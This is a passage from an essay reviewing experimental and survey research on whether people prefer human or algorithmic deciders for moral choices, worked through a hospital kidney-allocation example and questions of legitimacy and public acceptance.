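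This double standard is partly excusable, because a person may learn from a mistake that a fixed formula will repeat. But that doesn't justify choosing the worse forecaster. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers paid people for accurate forecasts and let them use either their own forecasts or an expert-built algorithm's. People were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

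The usual starting point for research on people's dislike of machine moral decisions is a set of experiments that Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published in 2018. People disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well (summarised in Hüholt and Szech, 2026, *Trusting machines with morality*). Bigman and Gray attributed this to a belief that machines lack a complete mind, because they can't fully think or feel. That explanation doesn't depend on indeterminacy, since people could want a compassionate decider even when the right answer is obvious.

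### What surveys find

The clearest evidence of a general preference for humans is in Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch's *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (2025). They asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a person or an algorithm should decide in ten scenarios, most of which involved some serious risk. Strong majorities in every country chose the person.

The researchers also tested whether information would change people's minds. A brief account of the human's expertise increased the majority by 3 percentage points, while a brief account of the algorithm's data reduced it by 11. Giving both reduced it by 8, the sum of the two separate effects. Among people who had had good experiences with algorithms, information about the algorithm was associated with a reversal of the usual preference. *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), an earlier and very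 preliminary study, found people about equally divided when they knew nothing about either decider. The risks in the later scenarios may explain some of the difference.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to explain such conflicting results with a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies. They concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. Otherwise, people prefer a human. A patient may therefore want a doctor to look for skin cancer even if a program is more accurate, because she feels her circumstances are unusual. Patient A could feel the same about a formula that turns five years of waiting into points.

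In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues studied something closer to the kidney case. Participants thought hospital staff had more agency and emotional experience, and that computer programs were freer from bias and error. When the researchers described a program as outperforming the staff, particularly on bias and error, participants switched to preferring the program. In other experiments on scarce resources, people valued impartiality and thought AI was more impartial, but still wanted a human to decide until the researchers drew attention to human bias.

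So the preference for humans seems to depend a good deal on beliefs about performance. A hospital could win support for a program that predicts survival if it published the program's error rate. It couldn't do the same for a program that chooses between A and B, because there is no criterion for what counts as an error in that choice.

The preference may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was close to zero in the most recent years. Responses were more negative in fields such as transport and public safety than in business, so the average may understate people's discomfort with serious decisions.

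### When people choose the machine

In some experiments, people prefer the machine even on moral questions. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had pairs of people, nearly all students, earn tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle. A decider would then redistribute the tokens within each pair. This moral question has no objectively correct answer, since people disagree about whether someone should keep what she earned by luck, effort or talent. The participants could choose either a person with no stake in the outcome, told to "make a fair decision", or an algorithm based on a survey about fair divisions. They chose the algorithm about 63 percent of the time.

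Chugunova and Luhan suspected that people would choose the algorithm to avoid a biased human. To test this, they ran a version in which everyone learned which of two paintings the others preferred, which can be enough to make people favour their own group. The share of people choosing the algorithm hardly changed, at 64 percent. Fear of bias doesn't seem to explain why most people chose it, though taste in paintings is a much weaker source of bias than race or class.

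Participants may also have chosen the algorithm because it represented the views of several hundred people, while the human decider represented only one. Someone who trusted the crowd more than a stranger would choose the algorithm even without a special liking for machines. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices, but this is only slight evidence against the explanation, because someone can think many people's judgment is fairer than one person's without being unusually cautious.

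Once participants saw the decisions, they were slightly happier with the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for what was decided. They also strongly disliked decisions that followed no recognisable fairness principle, which made up 13 percent of the algorithm's decisions and 3 percent of the humans'. The algorithm copied disagreement in the survey by making a separate random draw for each kind of token. For example, 76 percent of survey respondents left effort tokens with the player who had earned them all, so the algorithm did so 76 percent of the time. It could therefore let a player keep the tokens she had won by luck but split the ones she had worked for, a combination that few people would defend.

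Hüholt and Szech let people make a moral decision themselves or delegate it, in one group to another participant and in another to an AI they knew nothing about. The decision was whether to donate 5 dollars for a mosquito net for one child or 7 dollars for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. In the first study, 17 percent of participants delegated when offered the AI and 6.75 percent when offered another person. In a second, much larger study in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 percent.

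Most people still made the decision themselves, and the alternative to the AI was a random participant, not an expert. The result therefore shows that people who want to avoid a moral choice would rather give it to an AI than to a stranger. People were more likely to delegate when the choice was hard. In the second study, 41 percent of those who found it very difficult delegated, compared with 17 percent of those who found it very easy. The popular argument is that people should make the hard moral choices, but those seem to be the choices they most want to delegate.

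Hüholt and Szech suspect that some participants persuaded themselves to trust the AI. When participants could delegate to it, they rated AI's moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When they could delegate only to a person, the rating was 2.47 either way. These ratings fit the idea that people think better of AI when they need an excuse to avoid responsibility. But the effect is small, and a real donation may also have made people think harder about what an AI could do.

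### Making rules and applying them

People may mind less if a machine only applies moral rules that humans have made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) described companies that had to check their conduct against ethical standards, such as a ban on forced labour. In four studies, participants responded more favourably when an AI did the checking than when a human did. On seven-point scales, the difference was 0.35 points for a shoe company and about one point for a bank.

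The researchers think people trust the AI because it has no ulterior motives. To test this, they told some participants that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put profit before ethics. They expected the AI's lead to disappear, but it stayed at about 0.3 points. Participants still suspected the human of worse motives, so the explanation may be right, but the experiment didn't confirm it.

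The scenarios in these studies also favoured the AI over the human checker, because they stressed the company's financial temptation to cheat and usually mentioned that executives' pay depended on profits. The fifth study dropped the word "executive" and asked 302 Americans whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 favoured the AI, the average was 46.9 for applying existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. People were much more comfortable with AI applying rules than setting them, but on average they did not prefer it to a human for either task.

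This pattern supports having a committee set the kidney weights and a program apply them more than it supports having a surgeon decide each case.

### Task, role and stakes

The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why they disagree.

| Study | Who answered | What was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | The general public | Nothing real | Strong majorities for a human |
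| Chugunova and Luhan | People affected by the decision | Their own earnings | 63–64% of choices for the algorithm |
| Hüholt and Szech, second study | People with a decision to make for others | A donation, real for half the groups | 28% delegated to AI, 18% to a person |
| Nyilasy and colleagues, fifth study | Observers | Nothing real | Human favoured for making rules, nearly even for applying them |

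People's preferences probably depend on their role in the decision. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider about a fictional layoff. The people affected favoured a human decider, while those deciding on their own behalf were more willing to use AI than those acting for someone else. Hüholt and Szech also cite Gogoll and Uhl, who found that observers rewarded people less for delegating a moral decision to a machine than to a human. But role can't explain everything, because Chugunova and Luhan's participants were also affected by the decision, and they chose the algorithm. Losing a job is more personal than losing tokens, which fits Qin and Lu's point about personal treatment.

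The evidence is mixed on how people's stated choices about AI differ from their actual ones. In Hüholt and Szech's second study, making the donation real raised delegation to AI from 26 to 30 percent and lowered delegation to a person from 21 to 16 percent. The meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* likewise reports less aversion in more realistic experiments. But according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), Qin and Lu's meta-analysis found that people favoured AI more when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people who object to AI in a survey would accept it in practice, or the reverse. The two meta-analyses don't strictly contradict each other, though, since a realistic experiment can still measure attitudes.

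None of these studies compares questions that have a right answer with otherwise similar questions that don't, so they don't show whether people want a human *because* a question has no right answer. That would be the most useful finding for the popular argument. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* comes closest. Its experiments concerned an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague, and most participants would call that refusal neither good nor bad. In the first experiment, participants saw a manager's verdict and accepted it about equally whether the manager was human or AI. In the second, they saw conflicting verdicts from a human and an AI, and preferred the AI's only when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it.

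That is weak evidence that ambiguity makes people more willing to accept AI, because the preference appeared in only one combination. But it does not support the idea that ambiguity makes people insist on a human. The token and donation experiments do not support that idea either, since they had no agreed right answer and the machine was the more popular choice.

### When aversion is a mistake

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish aversion to an algorithm that performs better than people, to one that performs worse, and to one whose performance nobody knows. They think aversion appears to be a serious mistake only when the algorithm is better. They also borrow the phrase "tragedy of algorithm aversion" from Filiz and colleagues to describe the possibility that people resist algorithms most when the stakes are highest, and so lose the benefits of accuracy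 when accuracy matters most.

Suppose A wants a surgeon to predict how long each patient will live because she believes surgeons predict this better than programs do. If she is wrong, her preference gives the hospital no reason to use the surgeon's prediction, because she wants an accurate one. The hospital would serve her better by explaining the evidence. Sunstein and Gaffe recommend much the same, and the 11-point shift in the six-country survey suggests that a brief explanation helps a little.

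If A objects to a program weighing her five years of waiting against B's extra years of life, the hospital can't correct her in this way, because it has no record of correct answers to show her. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that a moral objection of this kind might be a considered judgment, an emotional reaction or a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb that works in some cases and fails in others. Even if A's objection comes from a heuristic, that doesn't show it is wrong in this case.

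People can also be mistaken in favoring machines. In Hüholt and Szech's first study, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, though they knew nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. If ignorance is a reason to discount people's preference for surgeons, it is also a reason to discount this preference for the AI.

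### What aversion may show that people value

One way to find out what people value in a human decider is to see whether they still prefer one after learning how accurate the machine is. Suppose 80 of 100 patients want a surgeon rather than a program to choose between them, and 65 still do after learning that the program predicts survival just as well. The other 15 apparently cared about accuracy. Some of the 65 may not believe the evidence, but others presumably want something besides accuracy.

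People might want to be able to argue with the decider. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), which draws on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, calls this negotiability. They might also want someone to understand what the decision means to them. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fifth study, 52 percent of participants considering who should make moral rules mentioned the emotion, subjectivity or complexity of moral situations.

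Such wishes give a hospital a reason to respond even if nobody can prove a human would choose better, because how people want to be treated partly determines whether being treated a certain way is good or bad for them. But the hospital has to weigh this reason against any harm the human decider would do. It should also give more weight to the wishes of patients who need a kidney than to those of members of the public who merely dislike the idea of a program deciding.

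Many of these wishes also don't require a human final decider. A surgeon who can't overrule the program can still explain the result to A, listen to her and ask the committee to correct a mistake in her file. A desire for agency doesn't support having a human final decider either, since Sunstein and Gaffe take it to be a desire to decide for oneself, and A doesn't do that if either the surgeon or the program decides.

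### Acceptance and the right to decide

A hospital has practical reasons to care about perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a decider has the right to decide. Suppose a new program would add 3 percent more years of life per kidney, but so many people distrust it that donations fall by 5 percent. Patients would then gain only 1.03 × 0.95, or about 98 percent, of the years they gain now. The hospital should take this loss into account even if the distrust rests entirely on a false belief about the program's accuracy. But the loss is a reason to delay the program or explain it better, and that reason would disappear if donors changed their minds.

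It is much harder to show that people's dislike of machines makes human authority legitimate. If most patients were prejudiced against surgeons of a particular race, a hospital might lose donors by employing them, but those surgeons would have just as much right to decide as their colleagues. Aversion to machines is different, since a program has no claim to equal treatment. The comparison shows only that popularity alone doesn't determine who has authority.

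A defender of human deciders could reply that democracies let preferences count even when they rest on mistakes, as when a voter misunderstands the evidence. If a legislature required surgeons to make the final choice, a hospital would normally have to comply, even if voters had overestimated how well surgeons predict survival. On Waldron's and Christiano's views, however, such a law has authority because it comes from a procedure that gives everyone an equal say. A survey of a few thousand people who haven't debated the question and won't be accountable for the result isn't such a procedure. It can give the legislature a reason to consider the matter, but it can't replace the legislature's decision.

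The same standard applies when people prefer the machine. Chugunova and Luhan's participants could reasonably let an algorithm divide their own earnings. But when the two members of a pair wanted different deciders, one member's choice was picked at random, so some participants got a decider they had rejected. If A is happy for a program to choose between her and B, her consent doesn't bind B. A surgeon's wish to be rid of a painful decision doesn't bind A or B, because she decides on behalf of her patients and can't give that power away merely to feel less responsible.

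An argument for human authority based on present attitudes could stop holding as those attitudes change. If aversion keeps falling towards zero, as it has among consumers, the argument will eventually favour machines, even if they have become no wiser or more accountable.

Acceptance can also rise without any real change in who decides. A hospital could apply Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about slight adjustments by letting its surgeon move each patient's score by one point. If A has 20 points and B has 23, she could raise A's score and lower B's, and B would still win by 22 to 21. She and the patients might feel much better about the program, but it would still have chosen B.
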